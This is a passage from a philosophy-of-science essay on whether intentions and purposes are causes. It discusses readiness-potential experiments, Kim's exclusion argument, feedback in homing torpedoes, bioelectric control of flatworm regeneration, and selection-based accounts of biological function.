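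Schurger and colleagues set the model's values to match how long people waited before moving, and the same values closely reproduced the early part of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction: if activity drifts all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a person is told to move, and those responses should be fast. Participants did Libet's task, but on some trials a click told them to press the button at once. The signal tended to drift negative before both fast and slow responses, but in the half-second before the click it was significantly more negative ahead of the fastest third than ahead of the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they had no way to predict it. The researchers also excluded the few trials in which someone said they had been about to move anyway.

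If the decision to move happens when activity crosses the threshold, it comes about 150 milliseconds before the button press. That is also when the participants said they felt the urge, so Libet's gap disappears. Schurger and colleagues cautioned that they had shown only that the readiness potential could reflect undirected fluctuations, not that it does. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, give a reason for that caution. They recorded 36 people pressing a button at their own pace and concluded that the signal carries information about what the press will produce, which pure noise would not.

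Even if the model is right, the felt urge may not cause the movement, because crossing the threshold might produce the two separately. But in the model, a purpose can still affect what someone does. Schurger and colleagues describe someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. Sooner or later they will reach for it, because they mean to drink it. A fluctuation may explain why they reach now and not half a second later.

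### Choices that matter

Flicking a wrist in a laboratory has almost no purpose, unlike reaching for coffee. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) describes a definition in which four features help make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside triggers it directly, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments look at only one of these features. Libet chose a movement that was as spontaneous as possible, which removed nearly every reason to make it at one moment rather than another.

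*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared pointless choices with ones that had consequences. On each trial, 18 participants saw the names of two charities and chose one by pressing a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks, their choice decided which charity would get a donation of $1,000. In the others, both charities got $500 either way. Participants took 2.3 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 1 second when it did not. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered and 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it did not.

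The readiness potential appeared as usual before the arbitrary presses but was missing or very weak before the consequential ones. The evidence that it was missing is weaker than the evidence for a difference. One statistical comparison was inconclusive about whether there was a small signal or none, and 5 of the 18 participants still showed the usual drift at a significant level before consequential choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The longer time taken over consequential decisions does not seem to explain the difference, which remained when the researchers compared the quicker participants on consequential choices with the slower participants on arbitrary ones.

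This makes it risky to generalise from Libet's students to people who are choosing a career or planning an invasion. But it does not show that consciousness controls such choices. The participants did not report when they decided, and there may be signs of unconscious preparation other than the readiness potential. Maoz and colleagues suggest that a different part of the brain weighs the options when the choice matters, and that an electrode placed to detect the readiness potential would largely miss that activity.

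### What people report about their own intentions

Another difficulty is that people have to recall, after moving, when they wanted to move. Gavenas and colleagues asked sooner. Their participants waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked, but if they heard a tone, they had to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to press. The average brain signal before the tone was the same whether people said yes or no, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference by about eleven to one. The usual build-up in the signal did appear on trials where the tone came too late for people to stop. When the researchers counted those trials as "yes" answers, they found a difference like the one an earlier study had found.

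So the early readiness potential is probably not the beginning of a conscious intention. Gavenas and colleagues think their result also counts against the older view that it marks an unconscious decision. Their simulation of that view produced a difference between "yes" and "no" trials that the real data lacked. But they assumed that people answer "yes" once the decision has been made, and someone who believes in unconscious decisions can reply that people would not know they had made one.

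Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, separated an intention from the movement that normally follows it. They worked with a paralysed man who had electrodes in the area of his brain that controls the hand. A computer detected when he tried to close his hand and stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The researchers could therefore close the hand when he had not tried to, or leave it still when he had. On average, cells in this brain area began to respond within a few hundredths of a second of when he said he had formed the intention, though the method could be off by more than a tenth of a second either way.

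The same experiment is a reason to distrust the clock. When his hand closed, the man dated his intention about 600 milliseconds before the movement. When the researchers prevented the movement, he dated the intention about 800 milliseconds before his hand would have closed. His report of when he had the intention therefore depended on what happened afterwards. He is one man with an unusual injury and long practice using the device, and other people may judge these times differently. But Libet's own students were aware of moving before their muscles were active. Reports that can shift by a fifth of a second are a weak basis for an argument about a gap of a third of a second.

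### If-then plans

Psychologists have run many experiments in which they change people's intentions and observe what those people do. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal, such as taking one's medicine regularly, from an implementation intention, which is a plan of the form "If X happens, I will do Y". In a typical experiment, everyone has the same goal, but the experimenters ask some people, chosen at random, to form a plan as well, such as "If I have finished breakfast, I will take my pill". They then compare how many people in each group do what they meant to do.

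In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of many such experiments and found that if-then plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. Psychologists usually call a difference between groups of half a standard deviation medium and one of four-fifths large. Later reviews of particular behaviours, such as exercise, have tended to find smaller effects. Averages from published experiments are also often too high, because journals publish successes more readily than failures. So the size of the benefit is uncertain and varies with the behaviour, but there is good evidence that forming a plan helps.

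In the notation of Woodward's test, the claim is this:

P(act | do(goal and plan)) > P(act | do(goal only))

Libet's experiment provides nothing of this kind. In the pill experiment, the experimenter randomly chooses who forms a plan, so the planners are not simply the more conscientious people. The instruction to write a plan might still affect behaviour in another way, such as by reminding people about their pills or revealing what the experimenter hopes to see. A control group that spends as long writing about the same goal partly addresses this problem. It also helps to look at when people act, because a general boost to motivation would not explain why people took their pills at the meal they had named, whether breakfast or supper.

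The philosopher Alfred Mele has used these experiments to answer people who draw sweeping conclusions from Libet. They show that an intention can affect an action hours or days later, far outside the range of Libet's clock, but not that its being conscious makes the difference. Someone who forms a plan has new thoughts and also a changed brain, and no group in these experiments has one without the other. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give people the same plan without their being aware of it and see whether it worked as well. Gollwitzer's explanation is that the plan puts the action under the control of the situation, so that the end of breakfast sets it off with hardly any further thought. If so, the earlier decision explains the action even if the person feels no urge when they act.

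### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument against mental causes that does not depend on timing. Suppose Libet had found the conscious wish a full second *before* the readiness potential. The wish would still have had some brain state underlying it, and that state could have sent the signals to the hand. What would the wish itself have added? Blakemore's claim that the brain "alone" accounts for action needed an argument at this point, and Kim supplied one. Applied to the patient who takes her pill after breakfast, it goes as follows:

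1. Her intention causes her hand to move.
2. Her intention depends on a state of her brain, but is not the same thing as that state.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So some physical state, presumably the brain state in question, is enough to make her hand move.
4. If one cause is enough to produce an event, nothing distinct from it causes that event at the same time, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two marksmen hit the same man at once.
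5. The intention and the brain state are not like two marksmen, because the intention depends on the brain state.
6. So her intention does not cause her hand to move, which contradicts step 1.

Anyone who wants to keep step 1 has to give up one of the others. If step 3 were false, a physiologist tracing the movement back through the nerves would at some point find a physical event with no sufficient physical cause, and nobody has found one. Kim wanted to give up step 2. He thought intentions could have effects, but only if they were physical, and he aimed the argument at philosophers who wanted intentions to depend on the brain and yet be more than brain states. He held that an intention can be defined by the job it does, so whatever brain state does that job in this patient is her intention. He thought the felt qualities of experience could not be defined this way and might have no effects,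 which is close to what Jackson believed in 1982.

Many philosophers are reluctant to give up step 2 because the same intention can exist in different brains, as Napoleon's marshals showed. Maxwell (2001), in *Evolution of Sentience, Consciousness and Language*, holds that thoughts and decisions are brain processes, but that an explanation by purpose does not reduce to a physical one. Both explanations are true of the same process, so the puzzle is that "there is too much comprehensibility in the world, not too little", and he thinks evolution explains how the two came to fit together. Kim can accept that there is only one process and still ask which of its features move the hand. If its physical features are enough, the fact that it is also an intention to take a pill seems to make no difference to the movement, and the original problem returns.

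### A pigeon that pecks at red

In his 1992 paper *Mental Causation*, Stephen Yablo attacked step 4. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so by the reasoning of step 4, its being red did nothing. That is absurd, since red is what she learned to look for, and she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the fact that being scarlet was enough does not rule out being red as a cause.

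Yablo added that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what made the difference and leave out what did not. "It was scarlet" is too specific to meet this standard, and "it was coloured" is too general. If the patient would have reached for the pill in any of the many brain states that carry her intention, then the intention is the proportional cause and the exact pattern of firing is too specific. Which cause is proportional depends on what one is trying to explain. The intention to drink the coffee has the right level of detail to explain why the reader reaches for the cup at all. If Schurger is right, it is too general to explain why the reader reaches at that instant, and a specific fluctuation in the brain explains that better.

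The comparison with colours is not perfect. Anyone who knows what scarlet is knows that scarlet things are red, but nobody could tell from a list of firing neurons that the person intends to take a pill after breakfast. Shades of red also resemble one another in hue, while the brain states that carry one intention may have little in common except what they do. And it would be strange to deny that the triangle's scarlet colour made the pigeon peck. Perhaps "red" is only the more informative answer, in which case Yablo has found the best explanation but not the only cause. Kim could also accept the example and say that this triangle's redness *is* its being scarlet. There would then be only one thing and so no competition, which is Kim's own reason for giving up step 2.

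Woodward's test favours the patient's intention as the cause for the same reason it favoured Napoleon's plan. If she had meant to take her pill at supper, her hand would not have moved after breakfast. But it would still have moved if there had been small changes in her neurons that did not change her intention.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that changing an intention breaks the test's rule against bypassing routes, because it also changes the brain, which may be what moves the hand. Woodward answered that the rule applies to separate causes, such as a shout that startles someone, and not to the state that an intention consists in or necessarily depends on. Other sciences don't require researchers to hold such a state fixed, which would be impossible. Engineers can't heat a gas without changing the motion of its molecules, but they still accept that temperature affects pressure.

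This reply is reasonable, but Kim's defenders are right to point out that the relaxed rule can count something as a cause even if it does nothing. Suppose the felt quality of wanting a pill had no effects of its own, but necessarily went with a certain brain state. Any change in the feeling would then involve a change in the brain, and often in what the person did, so the feeling would pass the test. Kim thought that a cause must bring about its effect, and that it is not enough for the effect to vary with it. Someone who agrees will want to know what the intention contributes beyond what the brain state already does, and Woodward's test isn't designed for that question.

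Neurons depend on molecules, and molecules on particles. If Kim is right that a sufficient cause at a lower level rules out causes at higher levels, then neurons seem to cause nothing either. Kim denied that this follows, because a neuron's powers are just those of its particles in that arrangement. But a defender of purposes can likewise say that an intention's powers are just those of neurons organised in a certain way. On that view, the patient's intention moves her hand just as much as her neurons do. Kim's question then applies only to any aspect of the intention that this account leaves out, and the obvious candidate is the feeling of wanting to move. Neither Libet's clock experiment nor the experiments with if-then plans varied that feeling while keeping the rest of the brain's activity the same.

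## A torpedo and a flatworm: purpose as feedback

A homing torpedo presumably has no feelings that could move its rudder. Yet it turns when its target turns, and if a current pushes it off course, it comes back. In 1943 a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer argued that such a machine has a purpose, and that scientists could study its purpose in the same way as an animal's.

### Steering by error

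Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by a thing's inputs and outputs, ignoring how it works inside. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, as a torpedo does when it hits a ship.

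They thought that only some machines are purposeful. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock's hands don't move towards any particular final condition. A gun works equally well whether its owner aims it or fires at random. But they called machines like a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried during their war work to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, which corrects errors.

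A simple steering rule shows how this works. Let *h* be the torpedo's heading and *g* the direction of the ship, both in degrees. At each step the torpedo measures the error, *g* − *h*, and turns by some multiple *k* of it:

new *h* = *h* + *k*(*g* − *h*)

Suppose the ship lies at 20 degrees and the torpedo starts at 0. The table shows the torpedo's heading over four steps in three cases. In the second case, a current turns it back 10 degrees just after step 2.

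| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.5, with a current | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | 15, then 5 | −25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 16.25 | −81.25 |

When *k* is 0.5, each step halves the error. When *k* is 2.5, each correction is so large that the torpedo overshoots by more each time. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. The torpedo needs no information about the current, because the current's effect shows up in the next measurement.

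Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same runaway swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. Such a patient shows no obvious problem at rest, but if a doctor asks him to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. This likeness led the researchers to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

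Feedback also removes the need for a future goal to act on the present, because the torpedo responds to an error it is measuring now. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect, and that scientists had rejected the useful idea of purpose along with backwards causation. But they did not claim that purposes are causes. They said that purposefulness, as they defined it, was independent of causality, and they left causes for others to discuss.

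If an engineer reverses the connection between the torpedo's sensors and its rudder, the torpedo will steer away from the ship. If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 18, the room will get cooler even though the weather and the heater haven't changed. By Woodward's test, then, whatever fixes the target in these machines makes a difference to what they do. This is a causal claim about a setting or a piece of wiring, and it leaves open whether either should be called a "purpose".

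### The marble in the bowl

The American philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that the definition was far too broad. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree also ends up in a definite spatial relation to something else. Taylor held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some outcome and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about.

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with the example of a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism with sense organs and controls were driving instead of a human being. The two cars behave alike during the chase. But a human driver would probably brake if a passenger shouted that this was the wrong man, and a mechanism that only tracks a moving figure would not. Watching the chase is therefore not enough to show that the two cars have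 the same kind of purpose.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted a stricter definition that didn't refer to desires and beliefs. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, credit him and the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff with identifying the two hallmarks of goal-directed behaviour. The first is persistence, the system's ability to return to its path towards the goal after something knocks it off. The second is plasticity, its ability to find a path to the goal from many starting points. The torpedo has both, since it recovers from the current and would have turned towards 20 degrees if it had started at 70.

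Plasticity can also mean reaching the same result in different ways. *Darwin's agential materials* describes newts that have extra copies of all their genes and enormous cells. Normally, eight to ten cells form the wall of a kidney tubule, but in these newts a single cell forms the tubule by bending round on itself.

A marble in a bowl also has both hallmarks. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. In thick syrup it would slow down as it approached the bottom, much as the torpedo's turns get smaller in the first column of the table. Rosenblueth and colleagues could have excluded the marble because it does not supply the energy for its own movement, which they required of active behaviour. But people doubt that a marble has a goal for other reasons.

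Nagel answered that the parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently. If an engineer cuts the wire between the torpedo's sensors and its rudder, both will still work, but the torpedo will no longer correct its course. Its ability to steer depends on how somebody connected the parts. The marble has no such connection to cut, because gravity and the shape of the bowl mean that an off-centre marble must be pulled towards the middle.

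This distinguishes the torpedo from the marble, though not sharply, since someone could flatten the bowl and leave gravity alone. Babcock and McShea prefer to count the marble as goal-directed. They think goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the marble has very little of it because it is so simple. They also accept that the sloping bank of a lake directs rainwater persistently and plastically into the lake. The drawback is that calling something goal-directed then conveys little about it.

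The British control engineer Howard Rosenbrock went further and argued for a purposive view of nature as a whole. In *Science, technology and purpose* (1992), he traced many of the unattractive features of modern technology to the assumption that nature and everything in it operates causally and without purpose, which has dominated science for nearly four hundred years. He had developed an alternative in his book *Machines with a Purpose* (1990).

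He drew on the variational principles of physics, which identify a path by a property of the whole path. Light passing from air into water, for example, bends so that it takes the quickest route between two points. A physicist can describe this as though the light were aiming for the quickest route, or can calculate the bend at the surface from the properties of air and water. Both methods give the same path.

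Rosenbrock also gave a purposive account of quantum mechanics, though he did not offer it as a contribution to science. He designed it to agree with the elementary textbooks, so no experiment could favour it over the usual account. He can fairly say that physics has not shown nature to lack purpose, but it gives no evidence of purpose either. His complaint about technology may be a good reason to design machines and jobs differently, but it doesn't make it more likely that light has aims. If everything in nature is purposive in this sense, people will also need another word to distinguish a torpedo from a gun.

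### A torpedo with no ship

Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo into an empty sea. Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that purposeful behaviour depends on signals from the goal, but here there is no ship and so no signal. The torpedo circles and listens, and anyone who knew how it worked would say that it was searching for a ship. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem, of the missing target, against accounts of purpose based on feedback. It is hard to dismiss, because people often look for things that aren't there, as when a man searches his house for keys that he dropped down a drain an hour ago.

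The natural fix is to locate the goal inside the machine. A thermostat's dial still points to 20 degrees when the heater has broken and the room is freezing. A torpedo might work by turning until a noise is equally loud in its left and right microphones, and it is built this way whether or not there is anything to hear. Such a target state can explain what a system does even when the system can't reach it, just as the woman's thought of dry papers explained why she got up although the window was jammed.

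But the repair does not settle *what* the torpedo is looking for. If the ship drops a louder decoy, the torpedo will chase that instead. It may have made a mistake, or it may have found exactly what it was after, the loudest noise around. The steering mechanism is the same on either description. The engineers wanted it to hit ships, but feedback alone does not make their purpose the torpedo's.

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues that goal-directed things are guided from outside. In his field theory, developed with Babcock, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure, a "field", that directs it from wherever it happens to be. A sea turtle follows the Earth's magnetic field to the beach where it hatched. A torpedo follows the sound that spreads out from a ship. Dung beetles steer by the Milky Way to roll their balls of dung straight away from the pile, so that other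 beetles can't steal them. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their direction.

McShea counts even a population of mosquitoes as a field. Caribou in the Arctic move away from places where mosquitoes are dense. No single mosquito guides a herd, but the whole population, which Babcock and McShea put at roughly 96 million pounds in Alaska at the summer peak, works like a chemical gradient. A field must also leave the thing it guides some freedom. In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) argues that persistence and plasticity appear when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed from above. By this account, a tram would not show persistence, because its rails prevent it from leaving its route and then returning.

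Putting shields on the beetles is a proper intervention, and it shows that the sky makes a difference to where a beetle goes. Babcock and McShea conclude that the field alone directs the animal, while the mechanisms inside it carry out the guidance. This seems too strong. The torpedo with the reversed connection moves through the same field of sound as the ordinary one, but it turns away from the ship. An engineer can use the sound to work out where the ship is, but the wiring determines whether the torpedo goes towards it or away. Babcock and McShea themselves point out that most things under the Milky Way do not steer by it, so something in the beetle must explain why it does.

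*Living systems are targeted* (2025) objects to field theory because it models organisms on artefacts and explains their ends without norms, the standards by which things can go well or badly for an organism. McShea can reply that a field must lie outside the part it guides, but not necessarily outside the organism. Cells in an embryo, for example, move along chemical gradients within the embryo. His other example of a field inside a body comes from experiments on flatworms.

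### Worms that grow back with two heads

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms that can regrow almost any part of themselves. Biologists have tried nearly every conceivable cut over the past century, according to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, and most of the pieces grew into complete worms. A middle piece normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, and then stops. This regrowth shows both persistence and plasticity, and it raises the question of what determines the form at which growth stops.

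The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues at Tufts University suspected that part of the answer was electrical. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and neighbouring cells exchange charged particles through channels called gap junctions. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces for about three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. They then moved the pieces to plain spring water, where octanol leaves the tissues within a day, and examined them three weeks after the cut.

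Of nearly 600 pieces, 25 per cent grew a head at each end. Another 72 per cent looked like normal worms, and the rest became shapeless and had no eyes. The researchers at first took the normal-looking worms for ones that the octanol had failed to affect. They then cut worms of both kinds again, leaving some of the new pieces in plain water and treating others with octanol or a different drug:

| Worm and treatment at the new cut | Number | Result |
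|---|---|---|
| Two-headed, plain water | 100 | 100% grew two heads again |
| Normal-looking, plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Two-headed, drug that changes cell voltage | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Normal-looking, same drug | 100 | 1% grew two heads |

For months, the two-headed worms grew two heads each time they were cut, until they were too small to cut again. Nearly a quarter of the normal-looking worms also grew a second head when cut again in plain water, as much as eight weeks after the first operation, although untreated pieces of that size never do. Those that grew only one head again had the same chance of growing two the next time they were cut.

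Durant and colleagues looked for differences between these worms and untreated ones. Several genes that mark heads and tails were normally active, and dividing stem cells were normally distributed. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the worms' tails were electrically more like heads. The researchers then tried a drug that makes the inside of the cells more negative. It turned a third of the two-headed worms back into one-headed ones, which stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the two-headed worms that received only the solvent remained two-headed.

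These experiments come much closer to Woodward's standard than Libet's did, because the researchers changed the supposed cause in both directions and the anatomy changed with it. They did not change the voltage alone, since drugs can have other effects and gap junctions let through small molecules as well as electrical charge. But switching off three of the genes for gap junctions also produces two-headed worms, so an unrelated side effect of octanol is unlikely to explain the result. The voltage measurements do not show whether voltage predicts which normal-looking worms will later grow two heads, because the dye showed only the outermost layers of cells and the researchers concentrated on worms that did grow two heads.

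### A new target or a switch

Levin describes the result as a change of target. Durant and colleagues use "target morphology" to mean the form that makes regrowth stop once the animal reaches it. A two-headed worm with undamaged genes stops growing, and if someone cuts off both heads, it grows two more. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin calls the target morphology a setpoint, like the setting on a thermostat, and writes of changing it "within standard hardware". Someone who wants a warmer room can likewise turn up the thermostat without rewiring the heating.

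Comparing a flatworm to a torpedo implies that the flatworm has a full feedback loop. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) describes one in which groups of cells sense the body's current form, compare it with the target form and act together to reduce the error. But the paper claims only that these processes "may" involve such a comparison, and that the cells "probably" use biochemical, mechanical and electrical cues. An engineer can point to the part of a torpedo that measures the error, but nobody has yet found the corresponding part of a flatworm.

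On a rival reading, there is no target at all, only a switch with two stable positions. Imagine that the marble's bowl has two hollows with a ridge between them. A simple equation behaves in the same way:

rate of change of *x* = *x* − *x*³

Let *x* represent the worm's electrical state, with +1 for the ordinary pattern and −1 for the two-headed one. The equation is only an illustration, not a model of real cells. At +1 and −1 the rate of change is zero, so *x* does not change. If *x* is above 0 it moves to +1, and if it is below 0 it moves to −1. If a drug pushes *x* from +1 down to −0.1, *x* will continue to −1 by itself and stay there long after the drug is gone. Another drug could push *x* back above 0.

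This reproduces the lasting change and its reversal, but nothing in the equation represents a two-headed worm or compares the present form with a future one. The torpedo's steering rule, by contrast, contains a separate quantity, *g*, that can be set to any value without changing the rest of the rule. Durant and colleagues call the worm's electrical state a switch, so the two sides agree about much of the biology but disagree about whether a state that a system settles into should be called a goal.

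Three-quarters of the normal-looking worms grow one head when cut, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have a new target. A thermostat reset to 25 degrees would consistently heat the room to 25. This is a difficulty for Levin's argument in *Bioelectric networks* that a two-headed pattern can exist in a one-headed worm before any injury. He compares this with the brain's ability to think about situations that aren't real.

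Durant and colleagues propose a model that explains the proportions differently. In a normal worm, a signal passing from front to back makes the usual anatomy by far the most likely outcome. Octanol interrupts the signal, and the altered voltage in the tail then prevents it from coming back. At the next cut, head-building and tail-building processes compete, and the result depends on chance. On this model, the normal-looking worm can grow a second head because it has lost the signal that normally prevents one, not because it has a plan for one.

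Other cases fit the idea of a stored target better. According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, if a deer injures an antler, an extra point may grow at the same place in later years, even though the original antlers have fallen off. The injury could have been almost anywhere on the antler, so a switch with two positions could not record it, and something in the deer must store the location. That record counts as a goal only if the cells also use it to correct their mistakes. An experimenter could test this by disturbing the growth halfway and seeing whether the point still ended up in the right place.

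In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) defend Levin's language on practical grounds. They want biologists to judge claims about goals by whether experiments can test them and whether they lead to new discoveries, not by philosophical commitments about which words apply to which things. The drug that restored one-headed worms might count as such a discovery. But a biologist who thought of the worm's voltage as a switch would also have tried to flip it back, so this success favours neither description. A better test would be an experiment in which the two descriptions predict different results.

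Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, are more cautious about the recent move to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas. They accept that an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with than a step-by-step account, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but they warn that it may leave things out. Their argument supports the usefulness of such explanations but doesn't show that the goals are causes.

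Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, examines how Levin's laboratory came to treat flatworms as a model of information processing. He finds that the researchers identify the agents in the worm partly by stipulation and partly from their experiments. A cell's electrical activity stands for an "informational state", a placeholder for details that later work must supply. Rorot thinks the approach can still be useful, since scientists often begin with such sketches. He compares the flatworm work favourably with claims about "plant neurobiology", which have had less independent support from experiments.

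If Levin is right that the two-headed worm has a two-headed target, then the worm has reached its target, and by the standard of feedback nothing has gone wrong. Most biologists would still call it abnormal, just as they would call a fever of 40°C unhealthy even when the body is holding its temperature there. Feedback can explain how a system reaches a target and stays at it, but it provides no standard for calling the target itself wrong.

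## A heart and a frog: purpose as a product of selection

Doctors judge a heart by how well it pumps. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but nobody would call it defective if it pumped well in silence. Pumping is the heart's function, or what it is for, and the noise is a side effect. Since the same beating produces both, something besides the heart's present activity may have to explain the difference. Many philosophers think the history of natural selection explains it. They think this history also provides a standard for judging when a part of an animal has gone wrong, which feedback lacked.

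### Why pumping and not thumping

One answer is that an animal needs its blood to circulate and does not need the noise its heart makes. The philosopher Carl Hempel gave a version of this answer in 1959, but he also wanted the function to explain why the heart is there. The need for circulation does not guarantee a heart, because an artificial pump can move blood too. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, added the example of his own left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from his blood even though the right one would normally be enough.

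Larry Wright, an American philosopher, proposed a different formula in 1973. The function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with changing the direction of the debate and regards much of the later work as refining its central idea.

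The formula needed refining. Suppose a man grips a pole and an electric current runs through him, clenching his muscles so that he can't let go. The current flows because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding it because the current flows. By Wright's formula, the function of his grip is to let electricity through him. Wright conceded the point and later required the consequence to be beneficial in some way. Disease raises a second difficulty. A heart too damaged to pump fails the first condition, because pumping is not one of its consequences, yet doctors want to describe such a heart as failing at its function.

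Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two philosophers who developed the selected-effects account, solved both problems by looking to the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Neander's version, in which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors leave descendants and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped. An emu's tiny wings descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection, including selection that only weeds out harmful mutations.

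William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have had natural selection in mind. This would refute the selection account if it were meant to define the word "function" as everyone has always used it. Millikan distinguishes her project from analysing how people use such words. She wanted to find out what functions are, as chemists found out that water is H₂O. People could recognise water before anyone knew that. Neander did start from usage, but from that of modern biologists, who know about natural selection.

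### Cummins's sundial

Cummins rejected the assumption that a function explains why something is there. He thought it does so only for things that somebody put in place on purpose, and nobody put hearts in animals. If a visitor asks why a sundial has an upright pointer, one can answer that its shadow shows the time, because the maker put it there for that reason. But suppose the pointer is really a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it ever since. The fragment still has the function of showing the time, but that is not why it is there.

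For Cummins, the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do one simpler task, and that task is the worker's function. In the same way, a physiologist explains the circulatory system by breaking its job of delivering food and oxygen into simpler tasks, one of which is the heart's pumping.

But the circulatory system can also produce a throbbing noise at various speeds, and the heart's beating explains how. Cummins didn't want to conclude that the heart is for making noise. He argued that this style of explanation is more valuable when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a throbbing noise by a throbbing heart does poorly by all three standards. But he allowed that if a psychologist needed the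 heart's sound to explain some mental capacity, making noise would be one of the heart's functions.

Cummins's account has more trouble with disease than Wright's. Cummins held that a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that can't pump has lost the function and can't be failing at it. Some of his supporters reply that biology doesn't need the idea of malfunction. Others reply that a malfunctioning heart is one that works in a statistically unusual way, which implies that if an epidemic damaged most people's hearts, the damaged ones would be working normally.

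Cummins's best objection was that explaining the heart's presence by what it does is like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. Any single heart has to exist before it can pump, but the selected-effects account concerns a long series of hearts. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* answers Cummins by adding a requirement about the past to his kind of analysis. Pumping hearts kept his ancestors alive long enough to have children, who inherited the genes for building a heart. Woodward's test separates pumping from noise here, at least in principle. Cummins would not have existed if those hearts had thumped without pumping, but he presumably would have if they had pumped without thumping.

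Biologists ask how a heart helps keep an animal alive, and they also ask why animals have hearts. A defender of selected effects can accept Cummins's answer to the first question. Only the selected-effects account is meant to explain why animals have hearts, and only that account makes it easy to count a heart as having failed.

### What the frog is snapping at

Millikan, Neander and others hoped that selection could also explain how a state of an animal's brain can be *about* something, and so how it can be mistaken. Their favourite example comes from an experiment on frogs. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

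The researchers placed a frog facing the inside of a grey metal hemisphere and used magnets to move small objects in its view, while an electrode recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. They found four kinds of fibre, each responding to a different feature of the scene. The kind they thought most remarkable responds to small dark objects with curved edges. It responded to the corner of a large dark square but not to its straight edge. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped firing when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

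Suppose that this signal makes the frog snap. One simple theory is that the signal is about whatever causes it, but then the frog could never be wrong. If a black disc sets the signal off, black discs are among the things it is about. On the selection theory, the signal is about whatever it is *supposed* to go with, given the history that put it there, and it can therefore occur when it shouldn't. Unfortunately, there are several accounts of what it is supposed to go with, and they disagree about when the frog makes a mistake:

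| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
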